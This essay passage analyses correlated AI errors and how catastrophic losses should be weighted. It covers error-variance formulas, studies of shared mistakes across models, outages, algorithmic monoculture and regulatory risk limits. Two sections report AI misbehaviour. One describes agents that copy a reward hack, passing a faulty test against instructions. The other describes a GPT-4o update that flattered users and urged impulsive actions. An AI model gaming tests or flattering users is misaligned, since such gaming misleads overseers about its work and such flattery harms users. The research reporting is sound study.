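Each decision contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, so n decisions contribute np(1 − p). Correlation adds ρp(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of decisions. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically is from its average, is the square root of the variance.

With p = 2%, the results are as follows.

| Average correlation ρ | Standard deviation, 1,000 decisions (average 20 errors) | Standard deviation, 1 million decisions (average 20,000 errors) |
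|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 140 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 14,000 |
| 0.05 | 32 | 31,000 |
| 0.2 | 63 | 63,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between errors matters, because 1,000 decisions form almost 500,000 pairs and the small effects add up. Making more decisions doesn't remove the problem. When errors are independent, the standard deviation falls from 22% of the average at 1,000 decisions to 0.7% at 1 million, but at ρ = 0.05 it stays at nearly 160%.

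The formula gives the same result for two systems that each make 1,000 decisions a day, with an average of 20 errors and a correlation of 0.05 between errors, even if their bad days differ.

| | Errors on an ordinary day | Errors on a bad day | Frequency of bad days |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | about 10 | about 118 | one day in 11 |
| System B | about 19 | 1,000 | one day in 981 |

A firm can estimate ρ by comparing the spread of its daily error counts with the spread that independent errors would produce. This would work within a few months for system A. But system B has a 77% chance of getting through 250 working days without a bad one, and its errors would look independent the whole time.

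Correlation between errors raises the expected loss only if errors cost more when they occur together. Suppose staff can fix 100 errors a day at $10 each, and every further error reaches a customer and costs $1,000. Independent errors would cost about $200 a day. System B's correlated errors would cost about $1,100 a day, even though it makes the same number on average. More than 80% of that comes from the rare day when everything goes wrong and 1,000 errors cost the firm $901,000.

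### A simulated firm whose staff defer to AI

*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) applies the same formula to a firm whose employees rely on AI. The essay, a student entry for a risk management prize run by Cambridge and McKinsey, simulates 200 employees. They make better decisions on average with AI, but they often accept its wrong answers and so make the same mistakes as one another.

A firm with AI had 38% lower average errors and 54% higher productivity than a firm without it. But the quarterly loss that only 1% of quarters exceed was 56% higher. A manager would see low losses in most quarters and reasonably conclude that the AI was working well.

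The result depends heavily on the assumption that 8% of quarters are crises, in which the AI becomes less reliable just as an outside shock makes good judgement more important. Hatmi took the 8% from the rate at which large IT projects fail catastrophically, which may have little to do with how often AI fails across a whole firm. It implies a crisis about every three years, so the 99th percentile must fall in a crisis quarter. If crises occurred less than once in 25 years, it would fall in a normal quarter, and the same measure might show no increase.

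The simulation also assumes that a single hidden factor links the errors, as in a standard model of loan defaults, and that most employees defer to the AI. Hatmi cites some evidence of such deference from a preprint in which about 80% of 1,372 participants followed an AI's advice even when it was wrong. But people may be more careful in their own jobs than in an experiment.

Hatmi describes the simulation as "A stress test, not a forecast". It shows that AI could reduce average errors while increasing the worst losses, but not how often this happens. Hatmi nevertheless concludes that the simulation understates the risk. This is doubtful, because one of the limitations listed in the essay is that people who influence one another sometimes become more accurate as a group, which would make the risk smaller.

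Average errors can also rise. In a version where employees were right 80% of the time on tasks beyond the AI's competence and the AI was right 55% of the time, adopting the AI raised average errors by 23%. A firm like this could notice the problem without waiting for a crisis if it measured errors as well as output.

Spreading the work across AI systems from different suppliers reduced the simulated firm's worst-case exposure by about 15%. Making employees record their own judgement before they consulted the AI reduced it by 36%, but also lowered output.

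### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several suppliers helps only if their models fail on different tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so the remaining errors may overlap more as models improve.

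Those percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of ρ. Kohli (2026) measured the correlation itself in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent.

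Dividing the number of models in such a panel by the bracket at the end of the variance formula gives the number of independent opinions the panel is worth. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The panel was hardly more accurate than its best single member. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so in some of the 51 cases the models may have had a defensible reading that most people didn't share.

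Average correlation can also understate how often all models fail at once, for the same reason it could not distinguish system A from system B. Chen (2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) gave 67 models a set of maths problems, and all of them failed on 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that this would happen on about 2.1%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true gap is uncertain, but Chen found a similar pattern in coding tasks.

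A firm might use a second model to check the first. Suppose one accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.5%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, when claims were judged from the models' internal activity. At those correlations, both models would accept 2.9% of false claims if they came from the same family and 2.2% if they came from different families. A checker from another family would therefore be better, but the pair would still miss over four times as many false claims as two models with independent errors.

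The benefit was even less clear in the actual tests. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, pairs from different families accepted slightly fewer false claims together than pairs from the same family (8.9% against 9.8%), but with another they accepted slightly more (8.9% against 8.4%). The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

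These correlations compare different models on the same question, so none of them can be used directly in the formula for a firm's 1,000 decisions. The firm needs to know whether one system's errors on different tasks tend to coincide, which depends on how similar the tasks are and on whether something, such as a faulty update, can affect all of them.

### Agents that copy one another

Errors can also become correlated because AI agents see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

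Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheating agent in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours over five rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the other agents. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

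In smaller teams with a shared record of past work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had passed, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of 172 agents (34%) that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

This behaviour may not be general. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it. Even so, a firm that tests its agents one at a time could seriously underestimate how often they would fail together.

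### One update, many firms

In July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hatmi cites an estimate that the crashes cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

A crash is a minor failure for most owners of a single computer. If the Fortune 500 companies had owned all 8.5 million machines, their losses would have averaged about $635 per machine. The total was large because the same fault reached many organisations at once, including airlines and hospitals, where other work stops when the computers crash.

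CrowdStrike's update was not an AI failure, but AI suppliers also update systems that many adopters share. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of an outage that costs the firm $5 million. If the outages are independent, about ten firms will have one in a typical year, and the combined loss will rarely exceed $100 million. If all the firms depend on one supplier and can only fail together, they have a 1% chance each year of losing $5 billion in total, and otherwise lose nothing.

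Each firm's own risk is the same in both cases, and so is the average combined loss of $50 million a year. A firm that considers only its own losses therefore has little reason to avoid the supplier everyone else uses. Regulators do have a reason, as do insurers, who fear having to pay many claims at once. The supplier can also limit the damage by releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the machines and checked the results, the update would have crashed about 85,000 machines.

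### Shared algorithms without a breakdown

Sharing a system can make decisions worse even when nothing breaks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking. The firm that chooses second hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

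If both firms use the algorithm, the second has to take the algorithm's next choice, and any mistake in the ranking affects both. With separate rankings, the second firm assesses the candidates afresh and may spot a good one the first missed. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, both firms can have good reason to choose the algorithm even though they would hire better people overall if neither used it.

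This result concerns the average quality of hiring, so it is not evidence that sharing an algorithm causes rare disasters. The result also requires the algorithm to be only moderately better than the firms' own judgement. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, both firms would be better off using it.

Another worry is that an applicant whom the shared algorithm rejects will be shut out everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each chose a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked applicants at random. But some of those applicants were probably unsuitable and should do badly with any competent recruiter.

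Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate these dangers. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing one may change which ten. They accept that separate algorithms bring in more information, though a single system that combined them could do at least as well. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also found no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it modelled.

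The argument about numbers is convincing for jobs but less convincing where there is no fixed number of places. If every bank used the same faulty fraud detector, for example, they could all freeze the same innocent customer's accounts, and no other customer would gain.

### A tiny share of a vast number of users

A change that does little harm in most conversations can still hurt many people if the product has enough users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, making it noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

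ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. If the update had led one user in a million to make a seriously harmful decision, that would have been about 500 people. By the rule of three, OpenAI would have needed about 3 million trial users without such a case to show beforehand that the rate was below one in a million. Nobody has published the true number, which could be much higher or lower.

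In October 2025, OpenAI reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of a mental health emergency. With 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, as Newser's *In a Week, 1.2M ChatGPT Users Show Suicidal Intent* (2025) reported.

These figures show how many vulnerable people bad replies could reach. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people a week. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. At this scale, a reduction that large could still leave thousands of people with poor responses. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since any group of 800 million people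 includes many who are suicidal, and some of them may have found the conversations helpful.

Harm spread over thousands of separate conversations would probably not count as a catastrophe under California's law, which considers only single incidents.

### Can gradual harm become catastrophic?

Some harms build up over time even though no single reply or decision looks like a failure. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Jiang and Liu describe a user who falls out with somebody and keeps asking an assistant whether this means people in general are untrustworthy. Each sympathetic answer may be acceptable, but together they could make the user more suspicious and isolated. Adding up the harm in each answer would miss this, because the effect of one answer depends on the answers before it.

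Such harm is hard to establish. A lonely person may use an assistant because they are lonely, become lonelier because they use it, or both. Li and colleagues stress that repeated use is not harmful in itself and cite research in which people felt less lonely after using AI companions.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that gradual harms could even end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. In this account, many smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until a further shock causes a collapse that could otherwise have been avoided. People more often imagine existential catastrophe as a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI.

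The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too distrusted and divided to respond together, so regional conflicts grow into wars.

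The scenario is coherent, but it is weak evidence that the smaller harms matter, because a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy society. Showing that the accumulated harms were decisive would require a shock that a healthy society could survive and a weakened one could not.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its long-term potential, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the more moderate view that slow-moving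 harms from AI are more likely to be serious than existential.

Whether harms accumulate also depends on how quickly people repair them. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage to public trust every year and society repairs half of the outstanding damage each year. The damage will level off at 20 units. If society repairs only 5% a year, the damage will level off at 200 units, although this will take decades. If nobody repairs any of it, the damage will grow without limit.

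The most worrying harms are those that also slow down repair. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that AI can weaken people's ability to notice and correct its mistakes. For instance, a user may stop checking after hundreds of good answers, and severe errors may be too rare to restore the habit. An organisation could then have fewer errors than before but leave more of them uncorrected. They offer this as a perspective, without data on how common the problem is.

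*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a related loss could occur even if every AI system does its job well. If AI does most of the work that economies and governments depend on, those institutions may have less reason to serve people's interests, and tracking error rates would not reveal the change.

Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms by proposing a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But Kasirzadeh does not work out how much accumulated damage would be too much, and without that threshold the monitors would not know when to act. It may be easier to track how long organisations take to notice and correct mistakes. If that time keeps growing, harm can accumulate even while the number of new mistakes stays the same.

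## Should a catastrophe count for more than its expected cost?

One large loss and many small ones can cost the same in the long run. In the worked example, this happens when one task in 250 million ends in a $50 million loss. A risk-neutral firm considers only the average cost, so it would be indifferent between a certain loss of $5 million and a 10% chance of losing $50 million. A risk-averse firm would pay more than $5 million to avoid the gamble.

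### The neutral view

On the neutral view, one accident that kills 1,000 people is exactly as bad as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Two failures with equal expected losses therefore deserve equal effort, as long as a dollar of prevention works equally well against both.

The main argument for counting a catastrophe at only its expected cost is that any other rule leads to more deaths. Suppose a government can spend £10 million on road repairs that would prevent ten deaths a year, or on a safeguard against a rare disaster that would prevent five deaths a year on average. If it counts each death in a disaster three times, it will choose the safeguard, and five more people will die in an average year.

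Engineers often take the neutral view of property. Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2012) explains that the usual criteria treat the loss of ten pumps in one accident the same as the loss of ten pumps across ten accidents, if the total risk is the same. Losing all ten at once may also stop production, but engineers can include that loss in the estimated cost of the accident. Some arguments for giving catastrophes extra weight are really arguments for including costs like this one.

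### Ruin

Suppose a $50 million loss would close the firm in the worked example. Without the agent, the firm makes a profit of $10 million a year. With it, the firm makes $16 million in any year without a large loss, but one task in 10 million causes a $50 million loss. The agent seems worthwhile because it adds $6 million a year before large losses, and the expected cost of those losses is $5 million a year.

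Over 20 years, the firm would make $200 million without the agent. With it, the firm has an 86% chance of closing in that time and can expect only about eight profitable years. After subtracting the large loss, its expected total is about $88 million. The annual comparison left out the profits a closed firm can no longer make. A risk-neutral manager who included them would reject the agent without giving the catastrophe any extra weight.

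The average outcome can also be very different from what happens to most firms. Suppose a firm has a 90% chance each year of growing by 30% and a 10% chance of losing everything. Its expected growth is 17% a year, so after 20 years the average firm would be 23 times its original size. But 88% of such firms would have closed, and the survivors would be 190 times their original size. An investor with a small stake in each of 1,000 firms would probably do very well, while a founder with only one firm would probably end up with nothing.

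Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function, in which an extra dollar is worth less to someone who has more. In the common logarithmic version, losing a given percentage of one's wealth lowers utility by the same amount, however wealthy one is. By that measure, a firm with $60 million would pay up to $9.8 million to avoid a 10% chance of losing $50 million, nearly twice the expected loss of $5 million. A bank with $5 billion would pay only $5.02 million to avoid the same risk.

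A firm has good reason to give extra weight to a loss that would take most of its capital, but little reason to do so for one it could easily absorb. Even for ruinous losses, the people affected may disagree about how much extra weight is justified. Shareholders who own many companies can average their losses across them, but the founder and employees usually can't. The public may not care much whether the firm survives if competitors can take over its customers.

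Humanity as a whole cannot spread its risk in this way. The argument from ruin is therefore strongest for harms that could permanently damage a whole society, and it has little bearing on accidents from which society would recover, however many people they killed.

### Irreversible harm

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall them. Suppose publishing would bring $150 million in benefits but carry a 10% chance that criminals would use the model to cause $1 billion of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of $50 million. If another year of study would reveal whether the model was dangerous, the developer should wait, even if the delay reduced the benefits to $130 million. Waiting would have an expected value of $117 million, because there is a 90% chance that the model would prove safe to publish and a 10% chance that the developer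 would publish nothing.

A risk-neutral developer would wait too, so this is another case where a fuller calculation favours caution without giving the catastrophe extra weight. But this depends on the year of study revealing something, because otherwise waiting would cost $20 million and bring no benefit.

Precautions can also be irreversible. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, points out that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to act early, but that people cannot recover the money they spend on insulating their homes, which is a reason to wait. Similarly, a firm that rebuilds its software around an expensive safeguard will not get its money back if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

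*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) says that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets stricter requirements as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. This applies more to mass harm than to most business losses, because a company can pay to replace a deleted database, but deaths are irreversible.

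### The dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) makes the best-known argument that uncertainty itself should add weight to a catastrophe. Weitzman called the result the dismal theorem.

One argument for giving catastrophes extra weight starts from the idea that money is worth more to people who have less. In a standard formula, the value of an extra dollar is C^(−η), where C is consumption as a share of its present level and η measures risk aversion. At η = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to a society that has lost half its consumption, and 100 times as much to one that has lost 90%.

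Suppose that future losses follow a bell curve, which has a thin tail, but that people have to estimate its width from limited data. The true width may be greater than their estimate. Once they allow for this, their forecast has a heavy tail, with extreme losses much more likely than under a bell curve of known width. More data make the tail thinner, but never as thin as a bell curve's.

In such a tail, as losses get larger, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability of the loss falls. The average value of that dollar therefore grows without limit as the calculation includes worse and worse outcomes. Taken literally, this implies that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce the risk slightly.

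Weitzman did not recommend that, but concluded that extreme outcomes could matter more than anything else in the calculation. As an example, Weitzman assumed a 5% chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, but called them "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

#### Does a limit on the value of a dollar solve the problem?

Pindyck objects that an extra dollar may become extremely valuable in a disaster, but never infinitely valuable. If its value has an upper limit, the average is finite even when the tail is heavy.

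Pindyck illustrates the problem with two distributions of future warming. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C, but one has a thin tail and the other a heavy one. The table applies Pindyck's formulas with η = 2 and assumes that an extra dollar stops gaining value once consumption has fallen by a certain percentage. The calculations with this limit are not Pindyck's. Each result is the average value of an extra dollar relative to its value without warming.

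| Fall in consumption at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 95% | 13 | 20 |
| 99% | 13 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13 | 298 |
| No limit | 13 | infinite |

The first two rows support Pindyck's claim that a thin tail can justify more spending on prevention than a heavy one. This happens because moderately severe warming is more likely under the thin-tailed distribution.

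The lower rows support Weitzman, who had anticipated the objection. A limit removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on where the limit is, which nobody knows. Weitzman based the limit on how much a society values its own survival. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the limit applies when consumption has fallen by about 99%. If it is 1,000 times, the limit applies at 99.9%, which makes the average value of an extra dollar nearly five times as high.

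*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) shows that a heavy tail produces the dismal result only if people are also sufficiently risk-averse. In Pindyck's heavy-tailed example, lowering risk aversion (η) from 2 to 1 reduces the average value of an extra dollar from infinity to 4, even with no limit imposed.

Nordhaus also suggests a practical test. Planners could decide how far from a geological fault to allow buildings by considering only earthquakes that occur at least once a century. They could then repeat the analysis for earthquakes that occur once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and so on. If the safe distance levels off, the tail matters but planners can still decide. If it keeps growing, they have the problem that Weitzman described. Nordhaus found no convincing real case of this, not even climate change.

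The theorem does not apply to the ruin of an ordinary company, because its shareholders can lose only what they invested. Weitzman accepts that the problem disappears when there is a known limit on total losses. The theorem could apply to AI disasters that threaten a whole society, but nobody has enough data to determine the shape of the tail of those losses. Nordhaus's test is still useful for such disasters because it can show whether a decision depends on the most extreme scenarios.

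### Limits on accidents that kill many people

Engineers can give large accidents extra weight by limiting how often they may happen. Under a frequency–fatality limit, accidents that kill N or more people may happen at most C/N^a times per year. The constant C sets the overall strictness, and the exponent a sets how quickly the limit tightens as deaths rise. With a = 1, the limit for accidents that kill 1,000 or more people is 1,000 times lower than the limit for accidents that kill at least one. With a = 2, it is a million times lower.

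An exponent of a = 1 is neutral. Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines* that every point on the line then has the same product of frequency and deaths. A higher exponent gives large accidents extra weight.

HSE considers it intolerable for a major industrial site to have more than a one in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills at least 50 people. HSE based this limit on the risk from industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit other dangers, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

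Analysts commonly use a = 1 to extend the British limit to other numbers of deaths. The Dutch guideline for hazardous installations uses a = 2 and applies to accidents with at least ten deaths.

| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended with a = 1 | Dutch guideline, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
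| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch figures are much stricter, but Dutch authorities may accept a higher risk if they justify it. The British figure is an outer limit, and companies below it must still reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that this judgement should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". British practice can therefore give large accidents extra weight even though a = 1 is neutral.

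Showing directly that an AI system's accident rate is below one in 100,000 a year would take 300,000 years without an accident. Its developer would therefore have to calculate whether the system met such a limit, as nuclear engineers do.

#### Why these limits can be inconsistent

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that frequency–fatality limits can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions.

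The limits can be unreasonable because a system fails if it exceeds the limit for any one size of accident, however few people it kills on average. Suppose accidents that kill N or more people may happen at most 1/N times a year. A system whose only accident kills 100 people and happens 0.011 times a year would fail, though it kills an average of 1.1 people a year. A system that exactly met the limit at every size up to 100 deaths, and had no larger accidents, would pass while killing an average of 5.2 people a year.

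Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example of how a limit on accident frequency can produce inconsistent verdicts. The limit allows 1/N accidents a year that kill N or more people. One system has an accident that kills ten people 0.1 times a year, and another has an accident that kills 100 people 0.01 times a year, so each exactly meets the limit. If a regulator treats them as one system and adds their limits together, the combined system has an accident frequency of at most 55% of the new limit. If the regulator keeps the original limit, the combined system fails, because it has 0.11 accidents a year that kill at least ten people. Either way, the two systems kill an average of two people a year.

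The same problem would arise with AI, because a developer can divide its work into any number of models and products. If each had its own allowance, ten products could together cause ten times as many disasters as one.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising average harm instead. A regulator following that rule can still give large accidents extra weight by treating harm as rising faster than the number of deaths. For example, it could count an accident with N deaths as N^1.2 units of harm, so that 1,000 deaths at once would count as about 4,000 separate deaths. The total expected harm across all systems would then be the same however the regulator grouped them.

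### Severity classes in aviation

Aviation regulators classify failures by severity rather than by number of deaths. For large airliners, European and US guidance links each class to an approximate limit on the average probability per flight hour of a failure in that class.

| Class | Typical effect | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
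| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. Regulators derived it from past accident rates. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one serious accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. They assumed an aircraft could have about 100 kinds of catastrophic failure, which left a limit of one in a billion for each.

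Whether these limits give catastrophes extra weight depends on the costs. The limits require a catastrophic failure to be a million times rarer than a minor one. If a minor failure costs $1,000 and a catastrophic one costs $1 billion, the limits are neutral. If a minor failure costs $10,000 instead, the limits are ten times stricter towards catastrophic failures than a neutral rule.

Regulators also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. This rule does not require a probability estimate, so it would be easier to apply to AI. PocketOS would have broken a similar rule, because one mistaken command erased both its database and the backups.

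### Why risk matrices can rank risks wrongly

Many organisations set priorities with a risk matrix, a grid with categories of frequency along one side and categories of severity along the other. The colour of each cell shows its priority, such as green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. Cox proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such a grid can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

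Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a two-by-two matrix divides each scale at 0.5. A risk is low if both numbers are below 0.5, high if both are above 0.5, and medium otherwise.

| | Frequency | Severity | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| Risk B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

The matrix ranks A above B, though B's expected loss is more than twice as large. Each risk's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. If that were true of every risk, the matrix would get every comparison between a medium and a low risk wrong, whereas a coin toss would get half of them right. Cox therefore calls matrices "worse than useless" for some sets of risks in which the more severe ones are rarer. More severe AI failures are generally rarer too, though their frequency and severity don't always add up to 0.75.

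*Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains why choosing the colours more carefully helps only a little. If two neighbouring cells meet at a severity of 0.5, a risk in the left cell with frequency 0.9 and severity 0.49 has an expected loss of 0.44, while a risk in the right cell with frequency 0.6 and severity 0.51 has an expected loss of only 0.31. Colouring the left cell green and the right cell red would give the larger risk the lowest priority. The same can happen along any edge between two cells, so a consistent matrix cannot have green and red cells that share an edge, and it needs at least three colours.

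Cox adds two more conditions. A small rise in frequency and severity should not move a risk straight from green to red, and risks of equal size should have the same colour as far as the grid allows. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all the conditions. The bottom row and the left column are green, the top right cell is red and the other three cells are yellow.

Such a matrix cannot compare rare catastrophes with frequent minor failures. The rarest failures all fall in the lowest row, however severe, and the mildest all fall in the left column, however frequent, so both kinds are green. Suppose the firm in the worked example divided its scales evenly, with likelihood running from 0% to 100% a year and losses from $0 to $50 million. Its 10% chance of losing $50 million and its near-certain $200,000 bill for minor errors would both be green, though the first has 25 times the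 expected cost.

Some organisations number the categories and multiply the numbers, which creates another problem because the numbers only show the order of the categories. Wolters Kluwer points out that in an example from the UK's aviation regulator, a "remote" and "hazardous" event appears twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one. If each step on either scale stood for a factor of ten, the first event would be 100 times as risky.

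These errors may be less common in practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested a matrix on 12 infections that Canadian patients might catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were usually rarer, as in Cox's argument, but every infection the matrix rated medium was still a greater risk than every one it rated low. The matrix made mistakes only when the researchers added hypothetical infections. However, the low category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, and the researchers had to choose the severity scores themselves. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to make them.

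### Probability neglect and invented numbers

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 that strong emotions lead people to focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. A policy that gives extra weight to frightening disasters could therefore build this bias into public spending.

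A mathematical model can also lead people to ignore how unlikely a catastrophe is, even when emotion plays no part. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. If we use the utility function in Weitzman's theorem and put no limit on the value of a dollar, society should pay that sum however small the chance of a collision.

But a regulator can give a catastrophe extra weight without ignoring its probability. If the regulator counts a disaster as ten times as bad as its death toll suggests, a one in a billion risk still matters only a thousandth as much as a one in a million risk of the same disaster. Jin and Lee (2025) note in *Position*, a paper on AI safety, that people often make the opposite mistake and underestimate rare events. An adopter who has never seen a severe failure may well do so. Sunstein's objection applies mainly to mass harm, which is more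 frightening than a financial loss.

A related objection is that the probabilities are guesses, so anyone can justify almost any policy by choosing a suitable number. Pindyck knew of no data that could establish whether the tail of future warming is thin or heavy. The evidence on AI disasters is even weaker, and giving catastrophes extra weight magnifies the effect of any error in the estimate.

Ignoring a risk because its probability is unknown means assuming the probability is zero, which is also a guess. It is often better to work out how likely the disaster would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $100,000 a year and would halve the chance of a $50 million loss. It is worth buying if the chance without it is above 0.4% a year. For the firm in the worked example, that is one loss per 250 million tasks. People who cannot agree on an exact probability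 may still agree on whether it is above that figure.

This calculation works well for a firm, which can usually estimate the cost of its ruin and may have near misses to learn from. For mass harm, both the probability and the cost may be uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so the result may be too imprecise to settle the question.

### What extra caution costs

Strict limits can prevent more good than harm. A medical AI system might save 100 lives a year but have a one in 10,000 chance each year of a fault that kills 1,000 people. It would cause an average of 0.1 deaths a year, a thousandth of the number it saves. Both the extended British limit and the Dutch guideline would count the risk as too high.

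HSE recognises that dangerous technologies can save lives. Its example is electricity, which kills people every year but saves many more by heating homes and powering life-support machines. HSE still regards risks above its upper limits as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons.

HSE defends its upper limits on grounds of fairness, since an activity may endanger people who neither chose it nor benefit from it. It therefore suggests limiting the annual risk of death to one in 1,000 for workers, but to one in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Fairness is a good reason to be strict about mass harm, but not about the ruin of a firm whose owners knowingly accept the risk for profit.

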